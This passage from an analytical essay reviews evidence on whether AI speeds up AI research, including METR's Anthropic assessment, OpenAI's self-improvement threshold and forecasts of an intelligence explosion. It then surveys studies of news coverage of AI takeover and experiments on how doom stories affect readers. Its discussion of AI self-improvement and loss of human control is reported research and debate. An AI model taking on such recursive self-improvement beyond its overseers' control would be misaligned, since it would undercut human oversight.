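Naam raised a different objection in November 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared the benchmark figures with data from OpenAI and Google about work that their own researchers give to AI. He used a stricter standard, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. He put that length at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly six hours for Google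 and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

This is a large gap, but it might not last under exponential growth. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, OpenAI would close the gap in under two years. Naam's stronger evidence is that the length of real tasks at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

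In 2014 Naam denied that AI was becoming general at all. By 2026 he was calling its abilities "impressive" and arguing about whether an AI can do sixteen minutes or nine hours of a researcher's work unaided. He now doubts that AI will progress as fast as forecast, and he may well be right again.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's feedback loop depends on AI improving AI, and until recently nobody outside the companies could measure whether this was happening. Two reports in November 2026 reached different conclusions.

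After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers. TheZvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's previous estimates were lower, at 1.5 or more in September and then 1.7.

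According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also said the figure might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

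The main difficulty is that outsiders can't examine the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that material. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Naam pointed to two other possible causes of the acceleration, Anthropic's catching up with its rivals and higher spending, which appears to explain much of it according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano.

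Anthropic's employees reported far bigger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI concluded that people were "still central" to AI development.

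The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a general capability index. That is about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, measured for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind its newest models still came mostly from people, though one of them credited an agent with important ideas. A survey of 101 research staff suggests they still value the tools. The median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people to keep their coding agents for three months.

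Even a real doubling would not be an intelligence explosion. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI doubles the pace of research only once. Ten years of work would then produce what would otherwise have taken twenty. If the pace doubled every year instead, those ten years would produce more than two thousand years' worth of research. The two cases are identical for the first year, and Anthropic had about one year of data. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project.

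OpenAI takes the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously enough to have a warning level for it. TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is OpenAI's own classification, but it would be odd to adopt it if the idea had no basis.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questioned a later step, the common assumption that once AI can do AI research, superintelligence in every field will follow shortly. Reed pointed out that the industry had narrowed its aims from general intelligence to programming and AI research. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A company could build machines that are very good at raising test scores but lack the judgement that METR tried to test.

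Sofge's complaint about missing evidence no longer holds, because there is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Some of that evidence is secret, and the two companies' results differ widely. There is still no evidence that the speed-up will reinforce itself for long.

### Forecasters who still disagree

The people who study these figures still disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, had moved his forecast later but now thinks that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's Swedish news report *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Mother Jones described the most extreme dates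 as outliers even among people who fear a takeover, most of whom expected the worst risks in a few years rather than months.

Other critics take the machines' abilities and dangers seriously but doubt that a runaway explosion will follow. Mother Jones gave some of their reasons. Recent gains have come with huge increases in money and computing power, and those increases may not continue. Researchers usually measure the gains on simulated tests, and the effects are sometimes harder to see in data on real work. These critics think AI could surpass people in many fields and still change the world more slowly than Kokotajlo fears.

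Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. According to TheZvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Naam calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of real research tasks that AI can finish.

Kokotajlo has at least given a date that others can check, and he will be proved right or wrong within about a year. Shermer could fairly have asked why this generation should be the special one, since Simon and Minsky had thought theirs was. That is a good reason to start with low odds, but it became a weaker one once people could measure what the machines do.

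### Uploading and endless life

Progress in language models has added almost nothing to the case for uploading. Hanson explained in 2008 that copying a brain would require scanning it finely enough to identify every part of every neuron, and then modelling how each kind of part turns its inputs into outputs. By then the Blue Brain project had modelled about 10,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Hanson expected good enough scanners and computers within a few decades, but thought the models of the neurons might well take longer.

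A high score in mathematics is not evidence about any of those steps. An AI that speeds up all of science might speed up brain science too, but somebody would still have to scan a brain and test whether the copy worked. Engineers have also built today's AI without copying anyone's brain, so they have less reason to try than Hanson supposed.

Shermer's roundworm is a better argument against Kurzweil's plan to live on as software than against machine intelligence. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists knew how they were connected, yet the wiring diagram alone did not tell them how the animal works. Engineers can build a language model without knowing how a brain works, but Kurzweil's plan depends on that knowledge.

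## How common the apocalyptic picture is in the news

A few memorable articles, such as *Businessweek*'s "nerd rapture" and *Time*'s cover about immortality, don't show what the press usually printed. Researchers have used content analysis to study tens of thousands of articles about AI, coding the texts by fixed rules and counting what they contain. Extinction and loss of control seem to take up only a few percent of the coverage, although that share has grown. But these studies cover AI in general, and probably very few of the articles are about the Singularity.

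### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) came closest to counting how often the Singularity itself appeared in the news. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had told the *New York Times* in 2009 that technologists were replacing religion. He and Ethan Fast collected everything the newspaper published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million articles, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. For each paragraph, three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, rated how optimistic it was about AI and ticked any hopes or concerns it mentioned.

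The list of hopes and concerns separates outcomes that other researchers combine. One item is a Singularity that benefits humanity, such as through immortality, and another is a Singularity in which machines replace or kill people. "Loss of control" (with Skynet as an example), job losses and military uses are also separate items. The list has no item for "nerd rapture", but a worker who read *Businessweek*'s sentence about "fleshy pulp" would have ticked the harmful Singularity.

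Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, which is fewer than eight a year and less than 3 percent of the 8,000 paragraphs. The true number may be lower, because they counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers ticked the box. When they checked this rule on military uses, 81 percent of the paragraphs it picked out were about military uses. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. However, some of the 8,000 paragraphs were about robots that have little to do with AI, which makes the percentage too low.

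The share of the newspaper's AI articles that mentioned this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

Fast and Horvitz illustrate loss of control by quoting the opening of Markoff's 2009 article about the panel that Horvitz co-chaired. The panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, but the opening paragraph counts because it mentions the possibility. A paragraph in which a scientist called the fear silly would presumably count too. The 231 mentions therefore show how often the subject came up, not how often the newspaper told readers to worry.

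In the newspaper's own index, "longevity" was among the terms most closely associated with AI articles in 2000–2004, and "doomsday" was among them in 2010–2015. This fits a change of mood from Kurzweil's promises to Hawking's warning, but the evidence is weak because a term needed to appear in only two AI articles to qualify.

Fast and Horvitz don't discuss the trend for either version of the Singularity. They say many of the hopes and concerns they tracked were rare, which may be why. In *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers on HackerNoon, one of them wrote that there is some evidence that extreme views, such as Kurzweil's and Hawking's, play an outsized role in the public imagination. If so, the amount of space the *New York Times* gave those views probably doesn't explain it.

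### Mostly business news

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) recorded the main topic of each article in a sample of 399, published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. An article that mentioned a danger only in passing would therefore be classed under another topic. "Threats" was the main topic of 34 articles, or about 8.5 percent, and science fiction of 15. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143, and science and technology of 96.

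That is a larger share than Fast and Horvitz found, but the paper doesn't define "threat", so some of the 34 articles may be about more ordinary dangers than a takeover. Half of the articles also described benefits of AI, much as Grossman did in *Time*.

Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised. Articles were fairly specific about lost jobs, privacy, misuse, ethical problems and the technology's shortcomings, and more specific about each of these than about any benefit. They were vaguer about threats to human existence and machines running out of control. This is the best statistical support for the complaint that reporters mentioned the catastrophe without giving the argument for it. The support is only partial, because a specific article can still be wrong, and a reporter writing about a company's new product may have had room for only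 one sentence about extinction.

Most of the sampled articles came from the *New York Times*, which supplied 1,475 of the articles the researchers drew from. The *New York Post*, the only tabloid among the five newspapers, supplied 14. Since the researchers sampled each newspaper in proportion to its output, they would have read only two or three articles from the *Post*, too few to show whether tabloids wrote about killer robots more often than broadsheets did.

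### When "dystopian" means losing a job

In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (2022), Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen read 1,039 articles about AI and automation published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1985 and 2020, and sorted them into ten frames. The most hopeful frame is "Gate to heaven" and the most fearful is "Frankenstein monster".

The frames' definitions are much less dramatic than their names. "Frankenstein monster" covers any crucial threat to humankind or to "what it means to be human", and its example is a machine that takes over jobs. This frame was especially prominent in articles about work. The example for "Gate to heaven" is a future in which nobody needs a job. Two articles about the same automated warehouse could therefore fall at opposite ends of the scale, even if neither mentioned superintelligence.

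A third frame, "Kasparov syndrome", is named after the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue and covers the fear that machines will one day overrule people. The example is again job losses, this time in a parcel department. Cools and colleagues also class "Shortcoming" as a dystopian frame, and it was one of the three most common. One of their examples is a 1989 report about translation programs that produced incomprehensible text. Stories about machines failing at their tasks therefore make the coverage look more dystopian, as stories about machines taking over do, although the two are nearly opposite.

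One group of researchers concluded that coverage leaned towards dystopia until the end of the 1990s and towards utopia afterwards. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found that coverage became more critical during the 2010s. The two findings are hard to compare because the researchers studied different outlets and counted different things as negative.

Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and the technology site Gizmodo into 14 groups by vocabulary. No group was about takeover or extinction. The largest, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", whose most typical words include "fiction" and "novel". But the smallest group had 77 articles, so if only a few dozen articles were about takeover or extinction, the software would probably have put them in larger groups.

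Nguyen and Hekman also searched the articles for terms related to four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. Extinction was not on the list, so an article entirely about Bostrom's paper-clip machine could have been counted as mentioning no risk. When they say that coverage grew more critical, they mean mainly that reporters wrote more about problems such as racist algorithms and invasions of privacy.

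### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun*, Fox News, the BBC and the *Times of India*. The other studies relied heavily on the *New York Times*, so this one is a useful check on them. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

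The researchers used software to find sentences about AI that contained words related to danger, such as "risk", "warn" or "weapon". Two people then read 200 of these sentences from each period. They classed 21 to 23 of the 200 sentences from before the release as being about danger to humanity as a whole, and 33 to 35 of the 200 from after it, a rise from about 11 percent to about 17 percent.

After ChatGPT, mentions of other dangers from AI grew faster than mentions of danger to humanity. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences and the solution in many of the others. Afterwards, it was the source in about two-thirds. Among the sentences that presented AI as dangerous, the share about danger to humanity fell from about a third to about a quarter. Mentions of fraud and cheating became more common, and warnings about unspecified "AI risks" roughly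 doubled. Some of those writers may have had extinction in mind, but a coder can't tell.

By a rough calculation from Ryazanov and colleagues' figures, sentences about danger made up at most a fifth of all sentences about AI after the release. If 17 percent of those were about danger to humanity, they made up about 3 percent of everything these sites wrote about AI, or a little less. The true share could be higher if many sentences described a takeover without using any of the danger words.

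The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement about extinction. They include coverage of the March 2023 open letter, but almost none of the executives who signed the statement.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, cover a longer period, January 2022 to October 2024. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from news outlets in 27 countries and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms each one reported. GPT-4o identified harms in 16,312 articles, 7.24 percent of which mentioned an "existential risk", a category that includes human extinction, wars that result from losing control of AI, and machines whose aims conflict with ours.

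About 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of the whole collection, mentioned existential risks. Half of the articles that reported harms mentioned social ones, such as lost jobs and political deception. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risks most often, in 9 percent of their articles that reported harms, and African outlets mentioned them least often. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent.

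These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 1,060 of the model's classifications and found that 14.6 percent were plainly wrong. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had located, mostly because of paywalls and dead links.

Allaham and colleagues had to add existential risk to the list of AI risks they started with, which other researchers had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Newspapers may have given extinction little space, but they apparently gave it more space than those policies did.

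In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same three researchers applied a different list of risks to 31,252 articles from a narrower set of countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social and economic effects. These results don't independently confirm those of the larger study, because the researchers collected both sets of articles from the same database over the same period.

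| Study | Outlets and years | Texts coded | Category nearest to takeover or extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | Over 8,000 paragraphs | Loss of control | Under 3% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | 399 articles | "Threats" as main topic | 8.5% |
| Cools and colleagues | *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, 1985–2020 | 1,039 articles | "Frankenstein monster", which includes job loss | Not comparable |
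| Nguyen and Hekman | Two newspapers and two technology outlets, 2010–2021 | 3,098 articles | None | Not counted |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, 2022–2023 | 400 sentences about danger | Danger to humanity | About 11% before ChatGPT, 17% after |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 168 news sites, 2022–2024 | 42,853 articles | Existential risk | 2.8% of all articles, 7.2% of those reporting harms |

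Three of these studies found a figure of about 3 percent. The agreement is partly luck, since one measured the share of paragraphs, another of sentences and the third of articles. In the third, an article that mentions extinction once counts as much as Yudkowsky's whole essay in *Time* would. Still, the studies used different outlets and methods, and none of them suggests that the end of the world dominated news about AI.

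Even a small share of a very large total can be many articles. The 1,180 that Allaham and colleagues found amount to more than one a day, and the researchers could retrieve only a quarter of the articles. Similarly, Ryazanov and colleagues found that about 1.9 percent of AI articles mentioned artificial general intelligence both before and after ChatGPT, but the number rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read the news in general would therefore have come across the idea nearly seven times as often.

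### Who gets quoted

Reporters mostly quoted people from companies. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 percent of articles cited someone from a business, 29 percent cited a scientist, and 24 percent cited an expert outside science. An earlier study by Brennen and colleagues, summarised by Ryazanov and colleagues, examined thirty years of American and British coverage and found that reporters favoured experts from industry over those at universities. In both countries, ten AI scholars received 70 percent of the attention given to scholars. Only 6 percent of the experts were women.

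In a study of the British press in 2018, Brennen and colleagues complained that industry dominated the debate. According to Allaham and colleagues, the study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, so neither side focused mainly on a machine takeover.

This choice of sources may help explain why the apocalyptic picture was rare. People who sell a product usually talk about what it can do for customers. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, 51 of the business articles mentioned only benefits and 15 mentioned only risks. If reporters kept quoting executives after some began to warn of extinction in 2023, those warnings would have appeared in ordinary business news. Ryazanov and colleagues found some signs of this. After ChatGPT's release, words for leaders became more common in sentences about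 AI, and the share of expressions built on "warn" tripled. But they didn't check who was giving the warnings.

A few reporters also had a lot of influence. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 writers in their collection, one of whom, Cade Metz, wrote nearly 200 articles for *Wired* and the *New York Times*. Whether such a reporter finds the Singularity silly or fascinating can affect a newspaper's overall coverage of it.

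### AI articles and Singularity articles

These studies can't show whether journalists treated the Singularity fairly. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI. Twenty are about the Singularity, and 15 of those call it a religion. The comparison then appears in 1.5 percent of the newspaper's AI coverage but in 75 percent of its Singularity coverage. Supporters of the Singularity Institute were complaining about the second number, which none of these researchers measured.

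Much of the best-known coverage also falls outside the samples. Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Cools and colleagues studied only newspapers, so they missed *Time*, *Businessweek*, *Rolling Stone* and the *New Yorker*. They may also have missed newspaper profiles of Kurzweil that focused on vitamin pills and living for ever without using the words "artificial intelligence". The most recent data end in October 2024, before the reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

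A headline such as "Rise of the Machines" can suggest a takeover that the article never mentions. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study by Roe and Perkins of 671 British news items about AI, but it covered only the headlines. None of the studies in this group coded headlines and articles separately and compared them, so the impression that takeovers appear more often in headlines than in articles is still based on a few examples.

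### The missing count of religious language

None of these studies has a category for religious language. "Gate to heaven" comes closest, but Cools and colleagues illustrate it with a 2010 *New York Times* article that used a religious phrase to make an economic claim, calling such technology a "holy grail" that would raise living standards. People would have to read the articles, because a computer search for religious words would count that one and miss Grossman's line in *Time* that "Death loses its sting", which contains no obviously religious word.

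A suitable study would start with every newspaper, magazine and tabloid article from 2000 to 2026 that uses "singularity" in the technological sense or discusses superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. The researchers would draw perhaps 400 articles at random from each of the periods 2000–2013, 2014–2022 and 2023–2026. In a sample that size, a result of 20 percent would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

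Two people would code each article independently, and different people would code the headlines without seeing the texts. They would record whether the article compares the belief to a religion, and whether the reporter, a critic or a believer makes the comparison. This matters because *Businessweek* used "nerd rapture" in its own voice, while Markoff was quoting Horvitz. The coders would record enslavement, extinction and unemployment separately. They would also note whether the article gives any reason why a machine would do harm, and whether the reporter accepts, rejects or merely reports that reason.

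The critics would be right about the press as a whole if half of the articles from the first period called the Singularity a religion in the reporter's own voice, without argument. If only 5 percent did, *Businessweek*'s sentence would be an exception that people happened to remember.

The researchers would also need something to compare the result with. Journalists have described Apple's customers as a cult and software salesmen as evangelists, and they write about climate change and nuclear war in the language of doomsday. Coding a few hundred articles on those subjects by the same rules would show whether reporters singled out the Singularity or use religious metaphors just as often for other subjects.

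## Whether such coverage changes what readers believe

Even rare stories matter if they change readers' minds. Critics say that ridicule stops readers from taking the arguments seriously, and that stories of doom frighten people or distract them from harm that AI already does. Defenders say that vivid stories draw people into a debate they would otherwise ignore. Researchers have tested in large experiments whether stories of doom distract people from present harm and found little support for this among individual readers, but there is much less evidence on the effects of ridicule.

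### The case for vivid stories

In *Life, but not as we know it* (2018), Luke Goode, a media scholar at the University of Auckland, accepted that much popular coverage of AI is sensational and potentially misleading. But he thought that knowledge alone wouldn't interest the public in a subject that is highly technical and mostly about the future. People also need "evocative stories" that catch their attention and give them something to imagine.

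He also accepted much of the religious description. He called the Singularity a myth, and as much prophecy as prediction. He used "myth" to mean a story that people keep retelling because it addresses their hopes and fears, whether or not it is true.

One of Goode's examples is the word "creepy", which people often use about AI. He thought it was more than lazy shorthand, because company secrecy and technical complexity hide how crime-prediction software and similar systems work. A reader who got that uneasy feeling from a film might then ask a good question about the police.

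Goode also saw that hopeful and fearful stories about the Singularity both tend to treat superintelligence as inevitable and to discuss the fate of humans in general, without considering how it would affect different groups. Questions about who owns the technology, who oversees it and whom it already harms seem dull beside a new form of life that might save or destroy everyone. He hoped somebody could rework the stories to raise those questions, but left it to others to work out how. His article therefore supports both the criticism that vivid stories distract readers and the defence of such stories.

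He based all this on films, news stories and online comments. He did not measure whether anyone who saw a story about killer robots went on to debate who controls AI.

People who work in AI also rely on familiar pictures of it. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The professionals struggled to keep up with the news and to explain their field to colleagues, friends and family. Anthis and colleagues concluded that people can readily draw on ideas they already have from outside AI, which supports Goode. But they also warned that it is hard to promote a nuanced position once people fall back on a particular frame. The phrase "nerd rapture" could have both effects, since it explains an unfamiliar belief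 quickly and may leave readers feeling that they need no further explanation.

Some campaigners doubt that stories about extinction get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They thought nearer harms, such as losing a job, raised more concern. This is a reasonable reading of the politics up to late 2025, but a campaign can fail for many reasons, and people can follow a debate without joining a movement.

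### What one article or one sentence can do

For her 2018 master's thesis at the University of Delaware, *From Skynet to Siri*, Lucy Obozintsev classified how 64 newspaper articles and CNN segments framed AI. The two most common frames were "social progress", in which technology improves lives, and "Pandora's box", in which it escapes control. She then tested both frames on students.

She made four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions. One said that industries like healthcare "may be revolutionized by emotionally aware technology". Another said that "the range of ethical and privacy concerns is enormous", and that insurers might raise fees for customers who showed signs of depression. The third contained both passages, and the fourth had only the neutral introduction. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and then answered questions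 about their feelings and opinions.

The version they read made almost no difference. It had no detectable effect on their fear, on how safe they thought AI was, or on whether they expected it to threaten the human race. The one significant result was that the two passages together produced more hope and enthusiasm than either frame would have predicted by itself. Obozintsev suggested that readers trusted the good news more when the article admitted the dangers. That may be so, but she ran about 36 statistical tests, and one or two would normally come out significant by luck. (The published statistics also imply 184 participants rather than 176, perhaps because the analysis included incomplete questionnaires.)

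The experiment was a weak test of doom stories. An article about insurers and mood-reading software gives readers no reason to expect human extinction, and Obozintsev did not check that the students had read it. The students' comments are more revealing because they show that the idea was already familiar, so a newspaper article could not easily introduce it. When she asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, most expressed concern about a threat to humanity, whichever version they were given. Their answers included "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

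Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a stronger test with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", and a second read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

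The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant. It was about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped almost completely.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, including a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains beside the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa beside the hopeful sentence. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. But it somewhat supports Yudkowsky's complaint about journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator, at least when the text is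 also frightening.

Newspaper readers normally get much more than a single sentence, and Bingaman and colleagues thought that stronger or repeated messages might do more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who heard far more at a 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

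So a long argument can change newcomers' minds, at least for an evening. But these people had chosen to attend, most were already worried, and there was no comparison group. Goode's argument suggests that the book's alarming title drew the newcomers in, but the result can't show whether it did.

Reporters can also give readers a less dramatic picture of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several short definitions of AI. The two most effective helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on AI as a conscious being.

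### Do doom stories distract people from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public weighs extreme risks. Some experts have blamed the stories themselves for this focus. One scholar quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" that are easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make what they describe the greatest risk. Goode valued stories that are easy to discuss because they get people talking.

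In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments, each with different participants, 10,800 in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

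In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions. The table shows how the answers of people who had read the doom headlines differed from the control group's.

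| Question | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause existential harm? | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Can AI cause existential harm? | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
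| Can AI cause immediate harm? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would immediate harm be? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would immediate harm be? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values account for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. By that standard, the doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm.

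Only one result in the table supports the claim that coverage of doom distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about doom thought present harms would be less significant, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the p-value was just above the usual threshold. The third experiment, which was larger, did not replicate this result, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The other differences in concern about present harms were all increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance.

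In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That is a fair summary for individual readers, but surveys that let participants rate every harm as serious don't show how a minister would choose if there were time for only one AI bill this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not simply distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

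Extinction has taken up only a few percent of newspapers' AI coverage, so it can hardly have displaced coverage of most other harms. It could still have kept those harms off the agenda of a government summit, but a survey of readers can't test that.

### Minutes after reading and years later

All these experiments measured opinions immediately after people read something. Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, and because they excluded earlier participants from each new experiment, the later ones can't show whether the first effect lasted. A quarter-point shift might vanish by the next morning, or it might grow if the same reader saw similar headlines every week for ten years.

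Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues came closer to measuring a lasting change in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They used a nationally representative survey panel and found that the amount of technology news people followed predicted changes in their support for AI. But people choose their own news, so someone who is becoming more interested in AI may read more about it and change their mind for other reasons.

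*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that political ideology and media exposure predicted Americans' views of climate science much better than their views of AI. If some outlets had taught their audiences to laugh at the danger of AI and others to fear it, media exposure would probably predict views of AI better than it does.

Polls show that many people worry about AI, but not what caused the worry. Obozintsev cites a poll from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, in which half of 2,200 Americans agreed to some extent that AI is "humanity's greatest threat" and 31 percent disagreed. The wording may have raised the figure, because people tend to agree with statements in polls, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants were much less alarmed about extinction when they could rate other harms too.

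According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI, and most favour regulation. In one comparison, voters rated large-scale risks to society as more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Frightening articles could have caused that gap, but so could films, worries about work or a general distrust of technology companies.

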